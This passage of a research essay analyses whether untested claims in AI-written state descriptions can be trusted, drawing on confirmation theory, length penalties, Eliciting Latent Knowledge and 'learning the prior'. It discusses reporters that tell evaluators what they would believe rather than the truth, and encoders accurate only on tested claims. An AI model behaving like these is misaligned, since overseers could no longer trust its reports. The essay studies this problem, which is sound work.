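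The econometrician Dale Poirier showed in 1998 that a Bayesian can still analyze such a model by giving every parameter a starting probability. The data may then change the probability of an unidentified parameter if the starting probabilities connect it to an identified one, as the thud raised the probability of the bicycle from 0.4 to 0.56. But there is always some quantity that the data provide no information about.

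### Less support for the longer description

Many Bayesians accept that the thud confirms the claims about the apple and the bicycle together, but say it confirms the pair less than the claim about the apple alone. Whether this is true depends on how they measure confirmation. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the difference measure is P(H | E) − P(H), the ratio measure is P(H | E) / P(H), and the likelihood ratio is P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

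John Earman had proved that when a hypothesis entails the evidence, adding a further claim to it reduces its support on the difference measure. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, objected that the proof never uses the irrelevance of the added claim, so it applies equally to highly relevant claims. He instead required the added claim to be probabilistically independent of the hypothesis, of the evidence and of the two together. He proved that the hypothesis and the added claim together then gain less support than the hypothesis alone, on both the difference measure and the likelihood ratio, even if the hypothesis only makes the evidence probable.

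Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, proved the same result from the weaker condition P(E | A, B) = P(E | A). In one of their examples, the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, the evidence is heads on the first toss, and the added claim is heads on the second. The added claim is not independent of the hypothesis, but it adds nothing to what the hypothesis implies about the first toss. For the difference measure, their proof gives

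support for A and B = P(B | A) × support for A,

which is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the apple and the bicycle.

Crupi and Tentori (2010) pointed out in *Irrelevant Conjunction* that the same dilution occurs when a prediction fails. Suppose there is no thud. The probability of the apple goes from 0.5 to 0.1, and the probability of the pair goes from 0.15 to 0.03. On the difference measure, the apple alone loses 0.40, while the pair loses only 0.12. Someone whose hypothesis has failed a test could therefore reduce the measured loss by adding irrelevant claims. If an encoder added statements about ten sealed rooms, each independent and with an even chance of being true, the loss would shrink from 0.40 to about 0.0004.

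Crupi and Tentori want a measure on which adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis weakens the evidence for it but not the evidence against it. None of the eight standard measures they examined meets both conditions. They recommend a measure called Z, which expresses a rise in probability as a share of the distance from the initial probability to 1, and a fall as a share of the distance to 0. The table applies Z and the other three measures to the example. The neutral value is 0 for the difference measure and Z, and 1 for the other two.

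| Measure | Thud: apple | Thud: apple and bicycle | No thud: apple | No thud: apple and bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 2.1 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.14 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Other Bayesians could accept that adding an irrelevant claim dilutes both confirmation and disconfirmation. Crupi and Tentori reply that this conflicts with the principle that a refuted hypothesis should get the lowest possible score. If the player opens the fridge and finds it empty, the claim about the apple is false, and so is any longer claim that includes it. Adding the bicycle therefore shouldn't improve the score. This seems right for descriptions, where a failed forecast is just as damaging however much untested text surrounds the error.

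The choice of measure hardly matters to the owner of the house. On all four measures, the thud gives the bicycle claim alone no support, since its probability stays at 0.3. Pitts, in *Irrelevant conjunction and the ratio measure or historical skepticism*, defends the ratio measure, which most people in this debate reject, and argues that an irrelevant addition should not change the support for the whole. A training score that depends only on forecasts also behaves like the ratio measure, because P(H | E) / P(H) equals P(E | H) / P(E), and adding the bicycle to H leaves P(E | H) unchanged. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objects that showing that the addition lowers the support only reduces the conflict with people's intuitions, without removing it.

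### Support for each part

Other solutions test whether the evidence supports each part of a hypothesis. Gerhard Schurz, whose work Sprenger reviews, counts a premise as irrelevant if the prediction would still follow after replacing it with any other premise. The apple and the bicycle together entail that the player will see an apple, but so would the apple and a piano, or anything else. The bicycle is therefore irrelevant, and the prediction does not confirm a hypothesis that includes it. Gemes developed a related approach based on the parts of a hypothesis's content. Sprenger regards both as promising but notes that they make the hypothetico-deductive account considerably more complicated.

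Schippers and Schurz (2017), in *Genuine Coherence as Mutual Confirmation Between Content Elements*, apply the idea to probabilities. They object that diluted support still counts as support, even where most people would see none. For example, observing that grass is green raises the probability of the claim "grass is green and the doctrine of Jehovah's Witnesses is true", but only because the first half of the claim has become certain.

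Their remedy is to break a hypothesis into its smallest relevant claims, which they call content elements. A part of the hypothesis is one of these elements or several joined together. Evidence fully and genuinely confirms the hypothesis only if it raises the probability of every part that the evidence does not already entail. If it raises the probability of some parts and lowers that of none, the confirmation is partial.

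The definition has to exclude irrelevant consequences, or nothing would ever meet it. For example, "The fridge holds an apple or there was no thud" follows from the claim that the fridge holds an apple, but hearing the thud lowers the whole sentence's probability from 0.95 to 0.90. Schippers and Schurz exclude such a sentence because any other claim could replace "there was no thud" and the sentence would still follow.

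If the bicycle is independent of the apple, the thud raises the probability of the apple from 0.5 to 0.9 but leaves that of the bicycle at 0.3, so it only partially confirms the description. If occupied houses tend to have both, the thud also raises the probability of the bicycle from 0.4 to 0.56 and that of the pair from 0.30 to 0.54, so it fully confirms the description. The difference measure distinguishes these cases less clearly, because the pair's probability rises less than the apple's in both.

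This standard can also disagree with a deletion test, because a sentence can be essential to a correct forecast and gain no support from it. The claims about the purse and the pocket are both active, but the printed total leaves the probability of each at 1/6, so it confirms neither.

Genuine confirmation is therefore the right standard for someone who wants to act on a single sentence. But applying it to the bicycle requires knowing P(B | A) and P(B | not A), and forecasts that never involve the cellar cannot provide those probabilities.

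### The encoder's track record

The owner can still argue from the encoder's reliability, which requires no connection between apples and bicycles. Suppose the encoder is equally likely to be good, with 90% of its claims true, or poor, with 50% true. Any given claim then has a 70% chance of being true. The owner checks ten claims and finds them all true. That result is (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely with a good encoder as with a poor one. The owner can therefore be almost certain that the encoder is good, and the chance that the next claim is true rises to about 90%.

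This reasoning is sound, and people use it when they trust a reference book after looking up a few things they already know. It has the same structure as the example of occupied houses, with the encoder's accuracy in place of the apple. But it assumes that the encoder is as accurate about unchecked claims as about those the owner checked.

If prediction tests checked a random sample of a description's sentences, correct predictions would support the untested ones too. When 30 of 100 sentences are false, a random sample of 20 has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing every false one. But prediction tests check only the sentences that affect a forecast, so the sample isn't random. If there are 20 such sentences and all are true, the predictions will all be correct whether the other 80 are true or false.

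Suppose instead that the encoder may be selective, right about 90% of the claims that affect forecasts but only 30% of the rest. The owner thinks this is as likely as the encoder being right about 90% of all claims. Ten successful checks are equally probable in both cases, so the odds stay even, and the chance that an untested claim is true stays at 60%. No number of further successes would change this, so the encoder's accuracy on untested claims is another unidentified parameter.

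The hypothesis that an encoder is selective resembles Goodman's puzzle, in which every raven is black if someone examines it by a certain date and white otherwise. People have good reason to dismiss the raven hypothesis, because a raven's color doesn't depend on when someone examines it. But an encoder's accuracy may well depend on what the tests examine, because training changes the encoder in response to those tests. In the system that Gao and colleagues built, the reward discourages a false claim about the fridge much more than one about the cellar. The owner should therefore initially consider a selective encoder more likely than not.

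Experiments with NLAs also suggest that a good record in one area is a poor guide to accuracy in another. The explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 were right about themes far more often than about details. When the MATS researchers trained their normal NLA, its score rose while its share of plausible claims fell, so a reader who relied on the score would have trusted the text more as it became less plausible.

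Testing the encoder on new games removes one weakness in the argument, because the encoder can't have adapted to those particular games. If its claims about fridges are correct in the new games, they are probably also correct about a fridge that nobody opens. The same applies to the silver coin if the new games include enough locked chests that players later open. But new games of the same kind leave the same kinds of claims untested. If no player ever enters a walled-up cellar, even a perfect record across a thousand games includes no test of a claim about what such a cellar holds.

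An encoder's correct predictions are evidence that it copies facts accurately from the history, so they also support untested claims that it copied from there. Suppose the game once printed that a caretaker had left a red bicycle in the cellar before walling it up. An encoder that accurately copies facts about fridges will probably copy this one accurately too, although the owner could also look up the original line. In the kitchen example, the history contains no such line. The encoder made up the bicycle, and a record of accurate copying is no evidence that its inventions are true.

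## Whether preferring the shorter description finds the true one

The encoder made up the bicycle, and a score based on forecasts alone does nothing to discourage this. One remedy is to penalize every word, so that the encoder keeps a sentence only if it improves the forecasts enough to justify its length. This applies Ockham's razor, the old advice to prefer simpler accounts, to a state description. The penalty removes the bicycle, but it also removes the silver coin and sometimes favors a short false sentence over a longer true one.

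### What a sentence costs and what it earns

A length penalty adds a price for words to the prediction error. Let E(d) be the average error of the forecasts from a description d, |d| the number of words in it and λ the price per word. Training then looks for the description with the lowest total cost,

C(d) = E(d) + λ|d|.

Deleting a claim c raises the error by Δ(c), the drop in score that a deletion test measures, and saves λ|c|. The claim is therefore worth keeping only if

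Δ(c) > λ|c|.

"The cellar holds a red bicycle" has six words and a Δ of zero, so deleting it improves the description's score under any per-word penalty above zero. The claim that the fridge holds a pear makes a forecast worse, so its Δ is negative and deleting it would improve the score even with no penalty.

A high penalty on length removes useful claims too. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per word, so that "the closed fridge holds an apple" adds 0.006. If one test in fifty opens the fridge, and the score on that test falls by 0.25 without the claim, then Δ is 0.005. The claim is true and active, but it is dropped because its penalty is larger than Δ. If the penalty per word were halved, the claim would add only 0.003 and would stay.

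The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, avoids an arbitrary penalty for length by measuring everything in bits. The total is the length of the description plus the length of a message that records the observations for someone who already has the description. An observation to which the decoder gave probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits to record. If the sentence about the apple takes 12 bits and raises the probability of seeing an apple from 0.1 to 0.99, it saves about 3.3 bits each time a test opens the fridge and finds one, so it shortens the total after four such tests. The sentence about the bicycle only lengthens the total, because no test depends on it.

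Training drops the claim about the bicycle whether or not the bicycle is there. It also drops the denial, "The cellar holds no red bicycle", which has the same six words and Δ of zero. Of the 59,049 possible descriptions of the ten sealed rooms, the shortest mentions none of the rooms, so it contains no true or false claims about them.

### Silence and denial

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes two principles that are both called Ockham's razor. Under the razor of silence, a writer should not assert that something exists if the evidence doesn't require it, and so would leave the bicycle out of the description of the cellar. Under the razor of denial, the writer should assert that the unnecessary thing does not exist, and so would state that there is no bicycle.

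Probability theory alone justifies leaving a detail out, because adding a claim to a description can never make the description more probable. In the earlier example, after the thud, "there is an apple" had a probability of 0.90, "an apple and a bicycle" 0.27, and "an apple and no bicycle" 0.63. Denying the bicycle was more probable than asserting it only because the bicycle started with a probability of 0.3. If nine in ten walled-up cellars held a bicycle, the last two figures would be 0.81 and 0.09. A length penalty doesn't favor denial either, because denying a claim takes as many words as asserting it.

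Psychology has examples of both razors. In 1903 C. Lloyd Morgan advised against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain its behavior. He concluded that the animal lacks the higher faculty, and he thought evolutionary theory justified this. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner argued that inner states could not alter the relation between a stimulus and a response, but he didn't deny that they exist. Denying that the bicycle is there requires an extra premise, as Morgan's conclusion did, such as that people usually empty a cellar before they wall it up. The length of a description is not evidence for that premise.

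Leaving out untested claims avoids errors but also loses information. If every test uses a single command, a length penalty removes the true claim about the silver coin along with the false one about the bicycle. If the robot never touches the wiring, the penalty would also remove a true warning that electric cables run behind the cellar wall. The builder would then be no better informed than someone who had not read the description.

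Readers can also take an omission to mean that something is absent. An owner who reads a room-by-room inventory with no entry for the cellar may conclude that the cellar is empty. A decoder can learn to make the same inference. If the encoder lists only the containers that hold something, the decoder will learn to predict an empty fridge whenever the description doesn't mention the fridge's contents. The encoder can then convey that the fridge is empty without using any words. But no prediction tests what is in the cellar, so training never determines whether leaving it out means "empty" or "unknown".

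### When the false description is shorter

So far, the shortest description has at least contained no falsehoods. It can contain them when one sentence covers both tested and untested facts. Suppose the kitchen has twenty drawers, all empty except the seventh and twelfth, which hold knives. In the tests, players open only the first three.

| What the description states about the drawers | Words | True? | Forecasts for the first three drawers |
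|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | Uncertain |
| Every drawer is empty | 4 | No | Correct |
| The first three drawers are empty | 6 | Yes | Correct |
| Every drawer is empty except the seventh and twelfth, which hold knives | 12 | Yes | Correct |

If correct forecasts for three drawers outweigh the penalty for four words, the false generalization scores best. Saying nothing scores worse because the decoder has to guess, and both true descriptions score worse because they are longer. A deletion test doesn't reveal the problem, because deleting the whole sentence spoils three forecasts, so the sentence counts as active. Someone would have to split the sentence in two to find that the half about the other seventeen drawers affects no forecast.

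If the drawers stayed shut in every test, the sentence about them would not affect any prediction, so the shorter description would leave it out. But if the encoder had to write something about each drawer, "every drawer is empty" would be preferred to an accurate list because it is shorter, whatever the drawers held.

The penalty favors the short generalization regardless of how strong the evidence for it is. Generalizing from a few cases is often reasonable, and three empty drawers are some evidence that a fourth is empty. But the penalty would favor the generalization just as much if players had opened only one drawer out of two hundred.

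Language models write false generalizations even without a length penalty. The agents in *ABBEL* played Mastermind, in which the player has to find a secret four-digit code. In their written beliefs, they sometimes wrongly assumed that no digit could occur twice. With ten digits available, 5,040 of the 10,000 possible codes have no repeated digit, so this false rule would not conflict with the answer in about half of all games with a random code.

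*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports a related experiment on what language models learn from contradictory text. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

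The largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The models thus modestly preferred the truth to random errors but did not prefer it to a consistent falsehood. They also did not prefer the truth when he replaced names consistently in Wikipedia text, so that every "France" became "Japan". In that test, models preferred the true paragraph in slightly under half of the pairs.

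Krestnikov tested the explanation that a model has to memorize each random error separately but can store a false rule once. He made a false rule longer, with 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. If models favored the more compact account, the share for the truth should have risen with the length of the false rule, but it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. He withdrew his earlier claim that the preference depends on description length. The 55.6% is an exception to his main finding, because a single false rule did lose some ground there, and he has no full explanation for it. His models had also read the false answers in their training text, unlike an encoder that makes up a bicycle. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about state descriptions, but it does not support the hope that learning to predict favors true regularities over false ones.

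Which description is shortest also depends on the vocabulary. If English had a word "knived" for a set of drawers that is empty except for knives in the seventh and twelfth, then "the drawers are knived" would be as short as "every drawer is empty". A theorem of information theory limits such effects. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. But that amount can easily exceed the difference in length between two descriptions of a kitchen, which is only a few words.

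In the vocabulary that Gao and colleagues chose for TextWorld, each fact names particular objects, and there is no word for "every", "not" or "empty". The encoder can't write that every drawer is empty or that the cellar holds no bicycle, so preferring shorter descriptions can't favor either claim. But it can convey that a closed drawer is empty only by listing nothing inside it, which is also how it describes a drawer whose contents are unknown.

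### Length penalties in practice

Gao and colleagues trained their system with two small rewards for compactness. For one of them, the redundancy reward, a separate language model checks each pair of facts in a description, and the reward falls for every pair in which the model judges that one fact implies or contradicts the other. This discourages both repetition and contradiction, but it doesn't identify which side of a contradiction is false. If a description says that a bicycle is in the cellar and also that the cellar is empty, removing either statement raises the reward by the same amount.

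The deletion reward is the share of facts in the updated description that are necessary for the forecast. During training, the system removes one fact at a time, makes the forecast again and counts the fact as necessary if the observation score falls by more than 0.05. If four of a description's ten facts are necessary, it earns 0.40, and dropping an unnecessary fact raises this to 0.44. The deletion reward has a weight of only 0.1, so the total reward rises by about 0.004. That can still decide between two candidates that forecast equally well, because training compares each candidate with the others in its group.

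The table shows the results for the four-billion-parameter model on TextWorld as Gao and colleagues added one reward at a time. The compression ratio is the number of words in the history divided by the number in the description.

| Rewards | Compression ratio | Observation score, next step | Observation score, nine steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and valid format | 47.8 | 0.685 | 0.345 |
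| Plus support | 24.3 | 0.730 | 0.541 |
| Plus redundancy | 46.2 | 0.729 | 0.562 |
| Plus deletion | 58.2 | 0.729 | 0.570 |

The last two rewards raised the ratio from 24.3 to 58.2 without harming the forecasts. For a history of 1,000 words, the description would shrink from about 41 words to about 17. The slight gains in forecasts nine steps ahead are within the noise. Brevity is not a merit in itself, since the descriptions in the first row were about as short as those in the third but supported much worse forecasts.

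More than half the words in the descriptions were therefore unnecessary for the forecasts. The comparison doesn't show how many of the deleted facts were true. Gao and colleagues recognize that a fact with no effect on the current forecast may matter for a later action, so they apply the deletion reward only late in training and keep its weight small. The steady scores nine steps ahead suggest that these precautions worked for facts that matter within nine steps. They don't protect a true fact that matters only after twenty steps, or only to a builder. The deletion reward also seems to leave some oddities in place, such as the fried cookbook in the paper's example.

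These rewards depend on strict mediation, because a leaky decoder, which gets information from outside the description, could forecast well even from a blank description, the shortest possible. Even the leaky system that Gao and colleagues trained often wrote too little when the next passage required many facts.

*ABBEL* uses a more direct penalty. Its agents rewrite their belief after every step. The penalty for a whole run is

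−k × max(0, L − T),

where L is the length of the longest belief in the run, T is a threshold below which length is free, and k sets how much memory matters compared with success. The task was to answer a list of questions by searching a database. Agents trained on two questions at a time and later faced as many as sixteen. The penalty cut the length of the longest beliefs by more than half, and the agents answered about as many questions correctly as agents trained without it.

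This penalty is meant to save memory, and it does so with little loss. It puts much less pressure on false claims than a penalty on every word would, because a false sentence increases the penalty only if it is in the longest belief and that belief is over the threshold. The experiment measured correct answers and memory, so it doesn't show whether the shorter beliefs were more accurate.

The MATS researchers who trained an NLA on false explanations also ran two experiments with text that was merely irrelevant. In the first, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every example explanation. After learning from these examples, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with that sentence. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 training steps.

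In the second experiment, Claude wrote praise of Carthage into the explanations themselves. For example, when a text was about to list something, Claude compared the list's momentum to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". This was only slightly harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. At the end, two explanations in a thousand still mentioned the name, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither included any praise.

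Neither experiment penalized extra words. The researchers attribute the result to a limit of 150 tokens per explanation. Once an explanation reaches the limit, every useless token takes the place of one that could help the reconstructor. A sentence that is the same for every text can't help, because it carries no information about which text the model was reading. The woven-in praise came with useful information, but the verbalizer could give that information in fewer tokens without the praise.

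If the people who write the examples have a fixed bias that adds nothing to the reconstruction, training under a length limit seems to remove it quickly. But the NLA that started from false explanations had the same limit, and almost all of its claims were still implausible at the end of training.

### Why informative falsehoods survive

The condition for keeping a claim, Δ(c) > λ|c|, compares the claim's contribution with its length, weighted by λ, and doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The sentence about Carthage contributed nothing, but many false claims in an NLA vary with the text and so help the reconstructor identify the activation. Some of these claims act as a private code, and others help because they are partly right.

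A partly right claim may even be the shortest way to convey what is right about it. For example, an NLA wrongly mentioned the Korean annals *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. That name conveys Korea, history and official records in three words, while a true phrase with the same content, such as "official records kept by a Korean royal court", takes eight. A length penalty that counts words would favor the false name.

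Length penalties also discourage caution. Suppose the encoder's evidence supports a 70% chance of an apple in the fridge. "The fridge probably holds an apple" is one word longer than "the fridge holds an apple". If the decoder prints only its most likely forecast, it will print an apple in both cases, so "probably" doesn't affect the forecast and the penalty removes it. This replaces an accurate report of the evidence with a claim that is false three times in ten. A score based on the full probabilities would do better, because it penalizes the decoder for treating a 70% chance as a certainty. Even then, "probably" survives only if it improves the score by more than the penalty for an extra word.

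Raising the length penalty λ doesn't solve this, because it first removes the claims that contribute least to prediction per word. A true claim about a rarely opened cupboard may well contribute less than a false name that identifies the subject of a whole passage.

### Simplicity in the program that writes the description

A different proposal is to penalize complexity in the encoder itself, in the hope that a program that states the truth is simpler than one that doesn't. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems honest and safe.

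The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault that contains a diamond and a camera. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters can do equally well on those. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state represents. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. Both answers are short, so a length penalty can't distinguish between them.

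In the kitchen example, a human simulator would be an encoder that writes whatever a person would believe after reading the history. Suppose the game prints that a caretaker put a coin in the chest, and much later prints a clue, too subtle for most readers, that he took it out. This encoder would still write that the coin is in the chest, even if the system had detected the clue.

The argument for penalizing complexity is that a human simulator must contain a whole model of how people see the world, while a translator only has to find a few concepts, such as "diamond", inside the predictor. ARC replies that the simulator's size depends only on the human model, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. The translator gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 1,000 lines of code and the translator takes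 10 lines for each layer of concepts between the predictor's physics and everyday objects. The translator is simpler below 100 layers, and above 100 the penalty favors the simulator.

ARC gives the example of a predictor that represents the world first as rigid bodies, then as molecules, atoms and finally fields, so that counting the people in a room takes more and more translation. ARC concedes that this isn't very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But it argues that other mismatches between human concepts and a network's could have the same effect, and that translating the internal workings of existing networks may already be complicated. Training a separate reporter for each narrow question makes the translator smaller, but a large enough predictor still reverses which description is shorter.

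A more promising version penalizes computing time. The simulator must reason through its model of a person for every question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy for the simulator, because its running time is then also roughly fixed while the translator's grows with the predictor. ARC could not rule out a set of training questions hard enough to make simulation take more computing time than translation, and left this open for research.

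Critics have also pointed out that a strong enough penalty on time favors a lookup table of the training answers, which is fast but useless for new questions. Preventing this requires penalizing size as well, but penalizing size is what favored the simulator in the first place.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a winning proposal to compress the predictor's state into a summary just sufficient to answer a set of questions, and to let the reporter see only that summary. This closely resembles a strictly mediated state description with a length penalty. In a counterexample to the proposal, the most compact summary may come from human simulation. A compressor could work out which situations a person would consider possible and how likely each would seem, then use the shortest code for the situation being conveyed. This summary would be shorter than any a direct translator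 could use because it would leave out everything that means nothing to people, but it would also reproduce their mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center cautions that it isn't clear any computer could find such a summary in a reasonable time, since the obvious method requires listing every possible world. The organization expects that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate human judgment in others. The counterexamples show that preferring simplicity can select the wrong reporter, but not how often it would.

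In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that if developers can't give feedback that depends on facts they don't observe, no feedback-based training that depends only on an AI's behavior is certain to produce an honest AI. This holds even if all the feedback during training is correct. The training may instead produce an AI that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, but nobody has measured the sunshine, so nobody can check an answer about it directly.

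A penalty on the number of words depends only on what the encoder writes, so it can't guarantee that the encoder reports the truth. A penalty on the encoder's size or running time also depends on how the encoder works inside, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it is still vulnerable to ARC's counterexamples. Friedl and colleagues rule out only a guarantee, so training with either kind of penalty might still happen to produce an encoder that reports the truth.

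## Whether human judgements of plausibility find the true description

We can't use a length penalty to choose between "the cellar holds a red bicycle" and "the cellar holds no red bicycle", but most people would find the second more plausible because they know roughly what cellars contain. The human prior is the probability that people give a claim before they take the prediction tests into account. Two researchers at OpenAI, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, proposed searching for a text that people find plausible and that predicts well. The search would reject many strange falsehoods, but where no prediction tests a claim, it would select whatever people expect, which can be wrong.

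### The proposal

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, starts from the problem that a neural network can fit its training data with a rule that no person would believe and that may fail when conditions change. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version of Christiano's idea with an example in which every husky in the training photos stands on snow. A network can recognize these huskies by their wolf-like look or by the white pixels in the bottom half of the photo, and both rules score equally well. The rule about white pixels fails on new photos, where some huskies stand on grass. A person who knows dogs but has never heard of huskies would have preferred the rule about the wolf-like look from the start.

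If there were little data, people could study all of it and make the predictions themselves. Christiano wants a method for billions of examples, where a person has time to read only a few pages of background. Call that background text z. The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and a model learns to imitate these judgments. People also judge how likely an answer y is to a question x if everything in z is true, and a model learns to imitate that too.
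2. A program searches for the text with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where both probabilities are the imitated human ones and the sum covers all the training data.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those as well, and both models train on the new judgments.
4. People use the winning text to answer a sample of the new questions. A model learns from their answers and handles the rest.

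The formula in step 2 is the logarithm of the product of the human prior and the probability that people would assign to the data if the text were true. By Bayes' theorem, the text that maximizes it is the one people would find most probable if they could take all the data into account. Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts is more likely, so they don't have to put a number on a whole text.

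For a state description, z is the description, x is the player's action and y is the observation. The model that forecasts from z acts as the decoder, but it learns to imitate a human reader. Christiano stresses in a comment on his post that nobody trains it to predict the data. Training it this way rules out the private codes that an encoder and decoder can develop together, because a human reader takes "the fridge is empty" literally.

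The proposal is far from a working system. Christiano wrote that his post came nowhere near a convincing argument that the approach was feasible, partly because searching over long texts may be much harder than training a network directly. Barnes called it more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) quotes her as saying on *AXRP*, a podcast on AI risk (Filan, 2021), that she and her colleagues had a promising direction but nothing in mind that seemed likely to work.

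### What the search does with an inert claim

Take a description with an inert claim c, and let r be the rest of the text. A reader makes the same forecasts from "r and c" as from "r and not c", so the data contribute the same amount to both scores and cancel. The difference between the scores is

log P(c | r) − log P(not c | r).

Suppose people give the red bicycle a probability of 0.3, as in the earlier example. The difference is log 0.3 − log 0.7, or about −0.85, so the search selects the sentence stating that there is no bicycle. That sentence is true, but it was not selected because of the data, and adding more training examples would not change the difference.

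The same procedure can go wrong with the locked chest. Suppose people think such a chest holds a gold coin with probability 0.40, a silver coin with probability 0.35 and nothing with probability 0.25. If the tests are too short to open the chest, the statement that it holds a gold coin scores highest of the three, even though it is false. If people's probabilities are accurate on average, claims they consider 40% likely will be true 40% of the time, and the search can't improve on that.

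New photos can show that the human prior about the husky rule was wrong, just as longer tests can for the claim about the coin, but no command will show this for the claim about the bicycle.

The search can also leave the cellar out. Removing a claim never makes a description less probable, and dropping the sentence about the missing bicycle raises the score by log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If people judged strictly by the rules of probability, the search would delete claims that no prediction tests, including true ones, just as a length penalty does. It would use the human prior to choose between a claim and its denial only when the description had to cover the subject. But people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, so a search guided by their judgments might add untested details.

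### Twenty claims that are each 90% likely

Suppose a description has to cover twenty matters that no test reaches, such as what lies behind each of twenty walls. On each, people consider one answer 90% likely. They are right about the odds, and the matters are independent. The search then writes the likelier answer every time. The probability that all twenty are true is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

On average two of the twenty sentences are false, and the reader can't tell which ones. The description as a whole is therefore probably false, since its probability of being true is only about 0.12. It is still the most probable complete set of answers, and reversing any one answer lowers that probability to about 0.014.

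The figure of 12% assumes that the claims are independent. If they are either all true or all false, the whole description is 90% likely to be true. At the other extreme, suppose a thief has robbed exactly two of twenty rooms, chosen at random, and the description includes a claim for each room that nothing is missing from it. Each claim is 90% likely to be true, but two must be false, so the whole description has no chance of being true.

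These errors come from writing a likely answer as if it were certain. Christiano meant the text to express uncertainty. One of his examples is a text stating that R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, is "uniform between 2 and 3". For such texts he replaces the term log P(z) with a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human prior and what the text states. If a text gives the bicycle a probability of q, the penalty is

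q log(q/0.3) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.7).

It is about 0.36 if the text rules the bicycle out, 1.20 if it asserts the bicycle, and zero if it gives a probability of 30%. Since the data don't favor any value of q, the best text states 30%. The reader learns only what people already thought, but isn't misled about how much anyone knows.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* finds the proposal ambiguous about whether to search for the single most probable text. Barnes said in the podcast that Christiano never intended such a search, but the *Notes* argue that concrete write-ups of the procedure are hard to read any other way. The difference may matter little for a claim that the data test, because enough data make one answer nearly certain. For the cellar, searching for the most probable text produces "there is no bicycle", while the other version of the proposal produces "there is a 30% chance of a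 bicycle".

A reader who acts on a description needs it to state probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that electric cables run behind a wall. Hitting a cable would cost the builder $2,000, and renting a cable detector costs $50. A builder who reads "there are no cables" skips the detector and loses $200 on average. One who reads "there is a 10% chance of cables" rents it. If the description says "unknown", the builder has to estimate the chance himself, and should rent the detector if his estimate is above 2.5%. "Unknown" is as useful as a stated probability if the builder knows as much about walls as the people who supplied the prior, but less useful if they know more than he does.

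### Assumptions that language models write into beliefs

The trained systems described in earlier sections don't use human judgements of plausibility. They start from language models trained on a great deal of human writing, and when the reward doesn't determine what goes into a description, the model's prior (what it tends to write) can. This prior can differ from a person's. People write about what is worth telling, so a walled-up cellar in a story usually has something in it. A person who has read those stories can allow for this when asked about a real house. A model might too, but a score based on forecasts doesn't require it to.

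The agents in *ABBEL* that assumed a secret Mastermind code couldn't repeat a digit may have imported a rule in this way, although the paper attributes the error to faulty reasoning. The assumption is plausible, since the instructions for Combination Lock, another game in the same paper, state that all the characters are different. An agent that wrote this rule down in both games would be right in Combination Lock but could be badly wrong in Mastermind.

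In Mastermind, the models corrected a belief when feedback contradicted it, but sometimes too late to win within the twelve guesses allowed. Models that saw the whole history could find such errors earlier. An agent that works from its own written belief still gets the instructions at every step, so it could check whether they contain a rule stated in that belief. But it no longer sees the earlier feedback, so it can't check the belief against that.

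Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*. Their agents, Alice and Bob, search the rooms of a simulated building and carry objects to a goal. In one run, when Bob had to predict what Alice would do next, he reasoned that kitchens are commonly associated with oranges, bread and bananas, and chose the kitchen as the first room to explore. The paper lists this as a failure because the task never stated that food was more likely to be there. An earlier prompt, which had the agents agree on rules for their beliefs, told them not to go beyond the task description, but Bob still used common sense at this later step.

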